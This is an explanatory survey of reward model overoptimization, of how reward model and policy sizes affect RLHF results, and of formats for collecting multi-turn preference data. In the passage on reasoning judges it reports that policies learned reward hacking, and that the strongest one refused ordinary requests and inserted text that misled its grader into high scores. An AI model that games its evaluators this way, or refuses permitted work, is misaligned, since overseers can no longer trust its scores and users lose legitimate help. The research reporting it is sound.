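A common explanation of Goodhart's law is that every measure contains some noise. Suppose that a response's proxy score is its gold score plus a random error unrelated to the response. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score then favors both good responses and responses with large positive errors. The more responses a developer chooses from, the larger the error in the highest score tends to be.

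Gao and colleagues worked out how much of the apparent gain is real. If the gold scores and the errors both follow normal distributions, the expected gold score of a response is

average gold + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

Var is the variance across responses, and the fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that reflects real differences in quality. With a gold variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the fraction is two thirds, so a response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward 2 points above average. If the error variance is 3, the fraction drops to a quarter, and the expected gold reward for the same proxy score is only 0.75 points above average.

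The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions a higher proxy score means a higher expected gold score, however noisy the reward model is. Noise can shrink the gain from further optimization but can't turn it into an expected loss. Gold reward did fall in the experiments, so either the errors had some other distribution or they were not independent of the responses.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines other error distributions and finds that the outcome depends on the tail, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. If errors are independent of quality and have light tails, as normal errors do, true quality can keep improving without limit as a developer relaxes the KL penalty, provided that quality has no upper bound. With heavy tails, huge errors are common enough that an extremely high score probably comes from one of them rather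 than from an excellent response. Selecting for higher and higher scores then brings average quality back down to that of the starting policy.

Heavy tails could therefore produce a rise followed by a fall, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them. They examined the scores that a 1.4B and a 7B reward model gave to thousands of texts. The 7B model's scores for text written by a language model were close to a normal distribution, as were the 1.4B model's scores for random tokens. Only the 7B model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high scores from the 7B model. If a policy used the best sequence they found for 1% of its responses, its average reward would rise by only about 0.03 for more than 13 nats of KL divergence.

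If errors are independent of quality, selection can never take average quality below where it started, whatever the distribution of the errors. This is because a better response is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, however, the gold reward falls below zero, the starting policy's level, when d is large enough.

The more likely explanation is that the errors depend on the response. Gao and colleagues gave length bias as an example. Longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the training data. But optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, and the reward model continues to score them higher even though the extra text no longer helps. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, and the noise effect regressional Goodhart.

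Proxy reward rose roughly in a straight line with d, and the authors interpreted the difference between its slope and α as the part of the gain lost to noise. They attributed β, and therefore the eventual fall in true reward, mostly to reward models failing on unfamiliar responses. On this reading, β is smaller for larger reward models because they remain accurate further from their training data. The authors based this interpretation on the fitted curves and did not test it separately. They also could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which makes their interpretation of α less certain.

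### How well the curves have held up

The gold model's preferences are an imperfect standard. Gao and colleagues published a sample of answers that a 12M reward model selected, using best-of-n, from a 1.2B policy's responses to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water.

| Samples | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
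| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The step from the sponge to the tornado is a small example of overoptimization. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer, so a policy can raise the gold reward in such an experiment and still give people a worse answer. A single riddle doesn't show how often this happened, and Gao and colleagues noted that individual questions don't follow the average trend. The experiment measures the mismatch between the proxy and its labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want, which they considered its main limitation. They also suggested that errors shared by the proxy and gold models might keep the results from carrying over to human preferences.

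The gold model's labels also never contradicted one another, which is unrealistic. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, using a 7B gold model and proxies from 7M to 1.3B parameters, and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Their best-of-n results followed a similar trend with reward model size. They included the flipped labels in this comparison because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see within their limit of 12,500 samples per prompt, about 8.4 nats. Cleaner labels and less optimization can therefore hide the overoptimization that a larger reward model is supposed to reduce.

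*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a theoretical reason for the early rise. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the starting point can improve the average gold score by more than σ√(2K). At 4 nats, the limit is 2.8 standard deviations. This limit applies even with a perfect reward model, so a larger reward model can bring the policy closer to it but never past it. The paper's experiments used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B, all much newer than the 2022 models, but mainly examined the amount of preference data. They covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

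Other researchers have extended the curves to methods without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant, as that response's reward. The policy is its own reward model, so the two are always the same size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO and two related methods to summarization with models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. In place of a gold reward, it used the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's.

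Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. In runs with weak limits on divergence, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1B model moved furthest from its starting point, and its quality began to decline almost at once. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with one of the three methods. This agrees with the finding that smaller reward models overoptimize sooner, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of a larger reward model from that of a larger policy.

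Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better supported than the claim that each method has its own formula.

The policy-size result is less certain. In the 2022 experiment, the larger policy showed no sign of peaking sooner than the smaller one. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that, with reward models that reason before their verdict, an 8B policy peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4B policy after about 320.

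## Experiments with current models: reward models smaller and larger than the policy

Since 2024, several teams have trained the same policy against reward models of different sizes. Most measured the results with public benchmarks instead of a gold reward. A benchmark with right and wrong answers can be scored without another model, but it covers only part of what a reward model is supposed to improve.

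### Gains in reasoning, little change elsewhere

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 13B policy with either a 13B or a 70B reward model, both trained on the same 60,908 preference pairs. The policy's average score across six kinds of benchmark was 56.8 before PPO, 62.2 after PPO with the 13B reward model and 62.8 with the 70B one. Most of the extra 0.6 came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where accuracy was 53% with the 13B reward model and 58% with the 70B one.

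The larger reward model was much better at choosing between finished answers. When each reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the untrained policy, the 13B model raised the average score on tasks with long answers by 5.8 points and the 70B model by 10.3. Little of this advantage carried over to the policies trained with PPO.

An 8B policy showed the same pattern. Its average was 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. Reasoning improved by almost four points, while factual knowledge and coding each fell by about one. When the team added mathematics and coding prompts to the training mix, the average dropped to 58.9 even with the 70B reward model, below the policy's starting average of 61.3.

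*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared 9B and 32B reward models for a 9B policy. About 40% of the reward models' training data was preference pairs from general chat, and the rest was mathematics and code answers labelled correct or incorrect. The table gives the PPO results with four or 16 responses sampled per prompt. The benchmarks are MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

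| Reward model | Responses per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

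The larger reward model did better on all four reasoning benchmarks and worse on MMLU. Its average advantage was 1.2 points with four responses per prompt and 0.6 with 16. With GRPO, the advantage was 1.6 and 0.8 points, so under both algorithms, sampling 16 responses instead of four cut the advantage by about half.

It was an expensive substitute, however. By the rule of thumb that scoring costs R/4P times as much as the policy's own work, a 32B reward model adds 89% to the compute for each of a 9B policy's responses, and a 9B one adds 25%. Four responses with the 32B model then cost about as much as 7.6 unscored responses, while 16 with the 9B model cost as much as 20. Under GRPO, the cheaper arrangement also had the higher average, 53.6 against 53.1. (This estimate leaves out the frozen copy of the policy.)

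Hou and colleagues also varied the policy's size. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench was 4.4% for a 9B policy and 1.9% for a 200B policy. A larger policy starts with higher scores and has less room to improve, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the reward model was too small.

### Does a larger reward model overfit noise?

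Hou and colleagues found the opposite on AlignBench, a set of open-ended questions in Chinese. They left out its mathematics and reasoning questions to measure general preferences, and policies trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better on the rest than those trained with the 32B model. They suggested that the larger reward model may have overfitted the noise in the preference data. A larger model has more capacity to memorize labels that reflect one labeler's mistake or taste, and the policy would then learn those quirks. Labels for mathematics and code are less noisy, which would explain why the larger model still helped there.

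They did not test this explanation. It could be tested by comparing each reward model's accuracy on its training pairs with its accuracy on held-out pairs, or by flipping some labels and measuring how much performance drops at each model size.

Two other teams made similar guesses. Ivison and colleagues added data from several other sources to their reward models' training set. This raised the 13B model's score on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better response, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the 70B model's only from 73.6 to 73.9. They suggested that the 70B model had more capacity to fit the noisy examples from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. *SoliReward* (2025) describes reward models for generated video with 1B, 8B and 14B parameters. Most of the improvement came between 1B and 8B. At 14B, the gap between the scores of good and bad samples narrowed on unfamiliar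 data, which the team interpreted as possible overfitting. This is the most direct evidence of the three, although a narrower gap does not necessarily mean that the model ranks more samples wrongly.

Style could also explain the AlignBench result. The benchmark uses a language model to grade answers, and such graders tend to favor certain styles. If the 9B reward model put more weight on style, the policies trained with it could have scored higher without giving better answers. Hou and colleagues did not test this either, but an experiment at NVIDIA shows that the effect of style can be large.

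### From 7B to 72B

Wang and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning policy with GRPO against reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. All four reward models started from Qwen2.5 models and were trained on the same preference data. The main measure was ArenaHard, in which a language model compares a policy's answers to difficult user requests with those of a fixed baseline. ArenaHard also has a style-controlled score, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

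The policy trained with the 72B reward model had the highest style-controlled score. The score of the policy trained with the 7B reward model depended heavily on whether style was controlled for, which suggests that much of its apparent improvement was in style. This fits the training curves, in which the policy earned more reward by writing longer answers under the 7B model, while answer length stayed much more stable under the 72B model.

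Accuracy on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, was about 3% higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one, or roughly one more problem solved. Code results differed by less than 1%. The larger reward model likely did less damage to abilities the policy already had, since the smaller ones led to lower scores in both mathematics and chat. The AIME gain did not come from scoring the policy's mathematics solutions, because the RLHF recipe excluded mathematics prompts.

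The experiment used only one policy and no human raters. Part of the difference may also come from stability, because training with the 7B reward model collapsed early unless the team added further safeguards.

Other recent experiments suggest that the benefit of a larger reward model levels off. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained a 7B policy to decide when to use tools for questions about images, using general-purpose Qwen2.5 models as reward models. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the policy started at 69.1. It reached 80.1 with a 7B reward model, 85.9 with 14B, 88.0 with 32B and 90.1 with 72B. Going from 7B to 14B added 5.8 points, while going from 14B to 72B added 4.2.

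*RANGER* (2026) used 8B, 24B and 128B language models to reward an agent that retrieves information from graphs. The agent trained with the 8B model did worse than an existing method. The 24B model gave a large improvement, and the 128B model only a marginal one beyond that. The 8B model gave the highest rewards and the 128B model the lowest. *RANGER* suggests that small models tend to err by giving too much reward, and that an agent can learn to exploit these errors. The three models came from different Mistral releases, so they differed in more than size.

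### When training matters more than size

A small reward model can also do better than a much larger one if it learns from better data. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method in which the reward model takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and scores how closely the candidate matches the reference. The model first learns to recognize whether two answers came from the same language model. This step needs no human labels, so the team could generate a very large amount of training data. The model then learns which differences people care about from a smaller set of human rankings.

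Dou and colleagues built 1.8B and 7B versions of their reward model, which performed similarly in preference tests. On science and engineering questions, for example, the 1.8B model beat the best competing reward model by 24.9 percentage points and the 7B model by 26.2. The team then used both versions, alongside conventional reward models, to train four policies with PPO, and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks.

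| Policy | Before RL | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | WorldPM 72B | POLAR 1.8B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

Dou and colleagues concluded that the 7B reward model was significantly better for RL than the preference tests had suggested. This holds for the Llama policy, where it led by 3.6 points, and for the 32B policy, where it led by 1.9. For the other two policies the difference was only about 0.6 points, so the benefit of the larger reward model depended strongly on the policy.

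The 1.8B model also produced better policies than the 72B WorldPM in all four cases, and it improved a policy 18 times its size by four points. POLAR had an advantage in this comparison because its models were given a reference answer during RL. But the reference answers don't account for the whole gain, since fine-tuning the InternLM3 policy on them left its average at 56.4.

In another set of runs with the InternLM3 policy, better training removed most of the 7B reward model's advantage over the 1.8B one. When the team trained conventional reward models on the same human rankings, the 7B model led by 2.1 points. Adding reference answers reduced the lead to 1.3, and adding the label-free training stage reduced it to 0.6.

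### A size sweep with generative reward models

The experiments described so far compared only the finished policies, and most varied only the reward model's size. Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of both the reward model and the policy, and followed each policy through training. Their reward models were generative judges that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately (answer-only judges) or after writing out their reasoning (reasoning judges).

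The task was creative writing. The data were pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and the story with more votes counted as better. The team fine-tuned a 32B model on 21,000 of these pairs as the gold judge, which agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge then labeled about 22,000 other pairs to train smaller judges with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B or 14B parameters. Answer-only judges learned to imitate the gold judge's verdicts, while reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with a reward for matching them.

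The policies had 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B or 8B parameters and were trained with online DPO, which generates new preference pairs during training instead of using a fixed set. For each prompt, the current policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and the policy updates toward it. The judge read each pair in both orders, and the training program discarded the pair if the two verdicts canceled out. Each step used 192 prompts, and the runs lasted about 460 steps.

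Every ten steps, the team saved stories from the policy and had the gold judge compare them with stories from other policies. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The expected share of wins for the higher-rated policy is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The highest-rated combinations were:

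| Policy | Judge | Peak gold Elo | Step of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B answer-only | 1736 | 450 |
| 4B | 14B answer-only | 1719 | 430 |
| 4B | 8B answer-only | 1549 | 460 |
| 4B | 8B reasoning | 1507 | 460 |
| 4B | 4B answer-only | 1488 | 420 |
| 4B | 14B reasoning | 1451 | 440 |

For a 4B policy, moving from a 4B to a 14B answer-only judge raised the peak rating from 1488 to 1719. This 231-point difference means the gold judge would prefer stories from the policy with the 14B judge about 79% of the time. Most of the gain came between 8B and 14B, when the judge was already larger than the policy, so the results showed no sign of the leveling off seen in the image and graph experiments. However, the policy with the 8B judge reached its best rating at the end of the recorded run and might have improved further.

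Larger reasoning judges also tended to train better policies, but the trend was less regular, with the 8B judge leading to a slightly higher peak than the 14B judge. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the answer-only judge trained the better policy according to the gold judge, even though reasoning judges had agreed with the gold labels more often beforehand.

An 8B policy trained with the 4B answer-only judge reached almost the same peak as a 4B policy trained with the 14B judge. For a developer, a larger policy costs more every time someone uses it, while a larger judge costs more only during training.

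Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of policy, judge size and judge type. For answer-only judges, peak Elo rose by about 145 points with each doubling of the judge's size and by about 186 with each doubling of the policy's. Going from a 4B to a 14B judge is 1.8 doublings, so the formula predicts a gain of about 260 points, close to the 231 observed. But the formula has six adjustable coefficients for 16 results, and the team did not test it on new combinations.

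### Why a larger policy might peak sooner

With a 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best at the end of the recorded run. The 4B policy peaked near step 320, after about 61,000 prompts, and the 8B policy near step 130, after about 25,000. The 8B policy reached the highest peak of the four but then declined. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had expected larger policies to peak earlier, but their two policies peaked at almost the same point.

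However, Gao and colleagues measured the peak in KL divergence, whereas Raychev and colleagues measured it in training steps. A policy that changes faster reaches the same divergence in fewer steps, so both results could be true.

If divergence grew with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did in 2022, the 8B policy's divergence at any given step would have to be about six times the 4B policy's for both to peak at the same divergence, since (320/130)² is about 6.1. But in 2022 the larger policy moved more slowly. The divergence records from the newer runs can't settle whether the 8B policy moved that much faster, because Raychev and colleagues had smoothed some of them and could not fully reconstruct how they had processed the rest.

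The kind of judge may matter more than the unit. With a 4B answer-only judge, the 8B policy peaked at step 450 and the 4B policy at step 420, so the larger policy did not peak early. An answer-only judge is closer to the scalar reward models of 2022, since neither writes any reasoning. The newer experiment agrees with the older one when it uses an answer-only judge. The early peak is therefore evidence about reasoning judges trained this way rather than about large policies in general. Raychev and colleagues did not identify its cause and ran each combination only once.

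### How far to trust the gold judge

All models in this experiment came from the Qwen3 family. The gold judge was an answer-only model, so it and the other answer-only judges may share preferences that have little to do with good writing. Its 79% agreement with Reddit votes is for stories written by people and may be lower for stories that a policy writes late in training.

To check the results, the team had a different model, a 235B member of the same family, compare stories from policies trained with answer-only and reasoning judges. It chose the story from the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 63%), which neither confirms nor refutes the advantage of answer-only judges. The check didn't compare policies trained with judges of different sizes, so only the gold judge measured the gain from 1488 to 1719.

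Repetition in the stories is another reason for caution. When the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4B parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's best point began with the same line. The gold judge receives only two stories at a time, so it can't detect repetition across thousands of them, but a person who used the model regularly would notice it.

An experiment with a gold judge from a different model family better supports the finding about size. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge to label data for Qwen3 judges, which scored one response at a time from 0 to 9. They then used each of four answer-only judges (1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B) to train 4B, 7B and 8B policies with GRPO. Larger judges generally delayed reward hacking and led to a higher peak in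 the gold judge's scores, as in the 2022 experiments. But by the end of training, every policy was hacking its judge. Most had reached the maximum score from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge had fallen.

Reasoning judges with 4B and 8B parameters seemed to solve the problem, because the policies' gold scores kept rising. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that their strongest policy, an 8B model, was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the gold judge into giving a high score. On ArenaHard's creative writing questions, a different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy was trained with a 4B judge but had learned to fool much stronger ones, so a rising gold score is good evidence only if someone also reads the responses.

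These reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained the judges only by reinforcement learning, the policies' gold scores fell, as they had with answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and their gold judge wrote no reasoning to imitate, so the two studies are less contradictory than they first appear.

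### Which size ratios remain untested

| Study | Policy size | Reward model size | Optimizer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 13B | 13B, 70B | PPO | Average up 0.6 with the larger model, mostly from GSM8K |
| Ivison and colleagues | 8B | 8B, 70B | PPO | Average up 0.9, mostly from reasoning |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B | 9B, 32B | PPO, GRPO | Average up 0.6 to 1.6; AlignBench worse |
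| Wang and colleagues | 7B | 7B to 72B | GRPO | 72B best on style-controlled ArenaHard; AIME 2025 up about 3% over 7B; code within 1% |
| Dou and colleagues | 7B, 8B, 32B | 1.8B, 7B | PPO | Average up 0.6 to 3.6, depending on the policy |
| Liu and colleagues | 4B, 7B, 8B | 1.7B to 14B, answer-only | GRPO | Later and higher peak, but reward hacking in every run |
| Raychev and colleagues | 4B | 0.6B to 14B | Online DPO | Peak gold Elo from 1488 with a 4B answer-only judge to 1719 with 14B |
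| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | 4B | Online DPO | With a reasoning judge, peak near step 320 for the 4B policy and 130 for the 8B |

For policies of 7B to 13B, these experiments cover reward models from the policy's size to about ten times larger. There is little evidence above that ratio. Anthropic's 2022 runs included much higher ratios, but only because some of the policies were tiny by current standards. Hou and colleagues also used a 200B reward model, but what they concluded from it was about policy size.

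Evidence on reward models much smaller than the policy is more limited. The lowest ratio in the table is about 0.06, for the 1.8B POLAR reward model and the 32B policy, and POLAR had access to reference answers. Ouyang and colleagues based InstructGPT's ratio of 0.03 on preliminary experiments but gave no figures for them.

The biggest gap in this evidence concerns large policies. A reward model ten times the size of the policy is practical for a 7B policy, but a 550B policy such as Nemotron 3 Ultra would need one with 5.5 trillion parameters. None of these experiments varied a mixture-of-experts reward model's total and active parameters separately, so they don't show which of the two numbers to compare with the size of the policy.

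## Collecting preferences over conversations

A reward model learns only from the judgments people give it. With a single prompt, the choice of what to compare is fairly clear, but a conversation contains many replies, so developers can ask people to judge the last reply, each reply in turn, or the whole conversation. They can also use the ratings that users leave in a chat product.

### What each kind of label means

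The simplest method is to show an annotator a conversation up to the user's latest message, along with two possible replies. This produces a final-turn comparison, a preference pair whose conversations are identical up to the last reply. The label means that one reply is the better way to continue from that history. It gives no information about the quality of the history itself. To see why, split a reward model's score into a part that depends only on the history and a part that also depends on the reply:

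r = h(history) + g(history, reply).

Both replies have the same history, so h cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. h could be 5 for a conversation full of errors and −5 for a flawless one, and the reward model's training loss would be the same. The method is also slow, because the annotator has to read the whole history to give one label.

Alternatively, the annotator can hold the conversation and choose between two replies at every turn. The chosen reply joins the history, the annotator writes the next message, and the model generates two more replies. Each choice produces another final-turn comparison. The annotator already knows the history, so has less to read for each label, but has to think of something to ask. These labels can't show where the rejected replies would have led, because nobody continued from them. For example, a clarifying question often looks less helpful than a full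 answer, even when it would have saved two turns of corrections.

In a whole-conversation comparison, the two conversations may differ at every turn. The annotator chooses the better one overall, so the label can reflect consistency or a question that proved useful later, but it doesn't identify which turn made the difference. *EthicMind* (2026), a study of emotionally sensitive dialogue, used this format to evaluate its system. Several annotators read each pair of complete dialogues and chose one or called a tie, and the majority vote determined the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, consider it prohibitively expensive to collect enough human labels of this kind for training, and generate the pairs with language models instead. They note that in widely used preference datasets, most pairs are single-turn or differ only in the last reply.

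User ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, cost the developer almost nothing to collect. Each rating means that one user liked or disliked a reply enough to click. There is usually no second reply to compare it with, so the rating can't show whether the model could have done better. Ratings also leave out users who didn't click, whose opinions may differ.

### One conversation in four formats

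Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. One reply, a₁, is a finished letter that cites a law. The other, b₁, asks which country the tenant lives in. The annotator, who is playing the tenant, chooses the letter and next asks the model to add the amount owed. The third message mentions that the tenant lives in Scotland, where the cited law doesn't apply, and the fourth asks for a corrected letter. With u for the user's messages, a for the chosen replies and b for the rejected ones, choosing at every turn produces four pairs:

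| Pair | Shared history | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ | a₁ | b₁ |
| 2 | u₁ a₁ u₂ | a₂ | b₂ |
| 3 | u₁ a₁ u₂ a₂ u₃ | a₃ | b₃ |
| 4 | u₁ a₁ u₂ a₂ u₃ a₃ u₄ | a₄ | b₄ |

If the annotator judged only the last reply, the same conversation would produce only pair 4.

Comparing whole conversations requires a second conversation, such as one where the model first asks about the country and then writes a correct letter. An annotator who read both would probably prefer the second, even though pair 1 trains the reward model to score the question as the worse reply. Both labels can be right, because one applies to a single reply and the other to a whole conversation.

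The tenant might also have given a₁ a thumbs-up and a₃ a thumbs-down. These are two separate ratings, not a pair, but a developer can still train on them by treating σ(r) as the probability of a thumbs-up. The loss is then −log σ(r) for a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a thumbs-down. In the Bradley-Terry loss, any part of the score that depends only on the history cancels. This loss has no second score to cancel it, so the score may reflect how cheerful the user was or how easy the request was, as well as the quality of the reply.

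The formats also differ in how much an annotator has to read. If each message has 50 words and each reply has 200, the four-turn conversation requires the following:

| Format | Words to read | Labels | Words per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Every turn | 1,600, plus 200 to write | 4 | 400 |
| Whole conversations | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| User ratings | nothing beyond the chat | 0 to 4 | – |

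In a four-turn conversation, choosing between replies at every turn takes a third as much reading per label as judging only the last reply, and a fifth as much as comparing whole conversations. However, the four labels from one conversation are less useful than four labels from separate conversations.

### Why pairs from one conversation must stay together

The four pairs overlap heavily. The first letter appears in the history of the other three, and one person wrote all the messages and made all the choices. If that person likes long replies, all four labels will probably favor length. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. If n results come in groups of m, and results in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

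n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. Take a test set of 1,000 pairs from 250 four-turn conversations, and suppose that the correlation between a reward model's successes within a conversation is 0.3. The test set is then worth about 526 independent pairs. If the model's accuracy is 70%, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points instead of 1.4.

Overlap does more harm when pairs from one conversation are split between the training and test sets. Suppose pair 2 is in the test set and pair 3 is in the training set. The history of pair 3 contains a₂ but not b₂, because in this format the conversation always continues from the reply the annotator chose. The user's next message may also reveal the choice, for example by thanking the model for a₂. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't directly reward a₂, because a₂ is in the history of both replies, but the reward model can still learn what this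 person prefers on this topic. Its test accuracy will then overstate how well it judges new conversations.

If individual pairs are split at random, a test pair will almost certainly share its conversation with a training pair. With four pairs per conversation and 5% of pairs in the test set, the chance that the other three pairs from a test pair's conversation are also in the test set is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Developers should therefore assign whole conversations to either the training set or the test set.

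Splitting the data by annotator tests a reward model more strictly than splitting it by conversation. Bai and colleagues report that about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data at one stage of its collection. If such data were split by conversation, most of the test set would come from annotators who also contributed to the training set.

### How developers built their datasets

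Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected helpfulness data by letting crowdworkers ask for help with any text-based task and having them choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at every turn. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. The team gathered 44,000 comparisons with its first model and 52,000 with replies that an early reward model had selected, usually from 16 samples. Another 22,000 came from policies retrained about once a week.

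Another 44,000 comparisons came from red-teaming, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two. The team left out every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. Their reward models were slightly more accurate on the first turn than on later ones, where accuracy stayed nearly constant as conversations grew longer.

DeepMind changed this procedure for Sparrow, a dialogue agent that can search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had the model write the user's messages as well as its own replies. Raters picked the best of several candidates for both, and the conversation continued from their choice. When the team collected data on the use of evidence, raters saw four replies, two of them based on search results. Their choice shows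 that they preferred one reply to the other three, but not how they would rank those three.

Raters had to do more work to provide the extra information. Before choosing, they had to say whether the model should search the web and then answer two questions about each reply, which makes nine questions per turn. They could also mark all the replies as poor, and the team used this to push the scores of those replies below zero. This partly makes up for the lack of information about absolute quality in comparisons. Glaese and colleagues also added a random reply from elsewhere in the dataset to each comparison, so that the reward model learned to penalize off-topic answers without taking more of the raters' time.

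Meta's preference data for Llama 2 was much larger, with 1,418,091 comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and rated how much better their choice was. By Meta's count, its dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, compared with 3.0 in Anthropic's data. Meta collected more multi-turn samples over time, but the average number of turns did not rise overall. It was 4.4 in the first batch, 3.6 in the eighth and 4.3 in the last. The average example still grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, largely because the model's replies became longer.

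The average number of turns per example is easy to misread. If a dataset makes a separate example from each turn of a four-turn conversation, those examples have one, two, three and four turns, for an average of 2.5. A few very long conversations can also raise the average of a mostly single-turn dataset.

This second problem affects NVIDIA's data, in which annotators judged only the last reply. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took real users' conversations with ChatGPT and generated new replies with 17 other models. Three to five annotators judged each of the 40,476 samples and gave a short written reason. The histories averaged 3.5 turns with a standard deviation of 4.1, which suggests that many were short and a few were very long. NVIDIA's previous dataset averaged 2.8 turns, even though only about 29% of its samples were multi-turn. If a single question counts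 as one turn, the multi-turn samples must have averaged about seven.

Public arenas collect votes from volunteers, who chat with two anonymous models side by side and choose the one they prefer. The research group LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 such conversations from the first months of its Chatbot Arena, now run by LMArena. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. It classifies 17.8% of conversations as multi-turn, counting only the first vote in each session. After voting, users can continue the conversation with two new models, which receive the earlier exchange. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds. Together with the multi-turn first votes, they make up about 42% of all votes, and in each case the user was judging replies that followed earlier conversation.

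In an arena, a vote after several turns compares whole conversations, but both models must receive the same user messages. If one model asks for the user's country and the other doesn't, the user's next message has to suit both, so a good question may never get a natural answer.

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena, where users can react to individual messages or vote on the whole conversation. The government publishes the reactions and votes as separate datasets. By February 2026, the arena had more than 250,000 votes. Developers could use the two datasets together to study which replies affect people's overall verdict. However, the license doesn't allow training on replies from proprietary models or some open ones. The site also doesn't require accounts, which makes it easy to use but prevents developers from splitting the data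 by user.

| Dataset | Comparisons | What people judged | Published measure of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | about 118,000 | Two replies at every turn | 3.0 turns on average (Meta's count) |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | about 44,000 | Two replies at every turn | 3.0 turns on average (Meta's count) |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 1,418,091 | Two replies to the same history | 3.9 turns on average |
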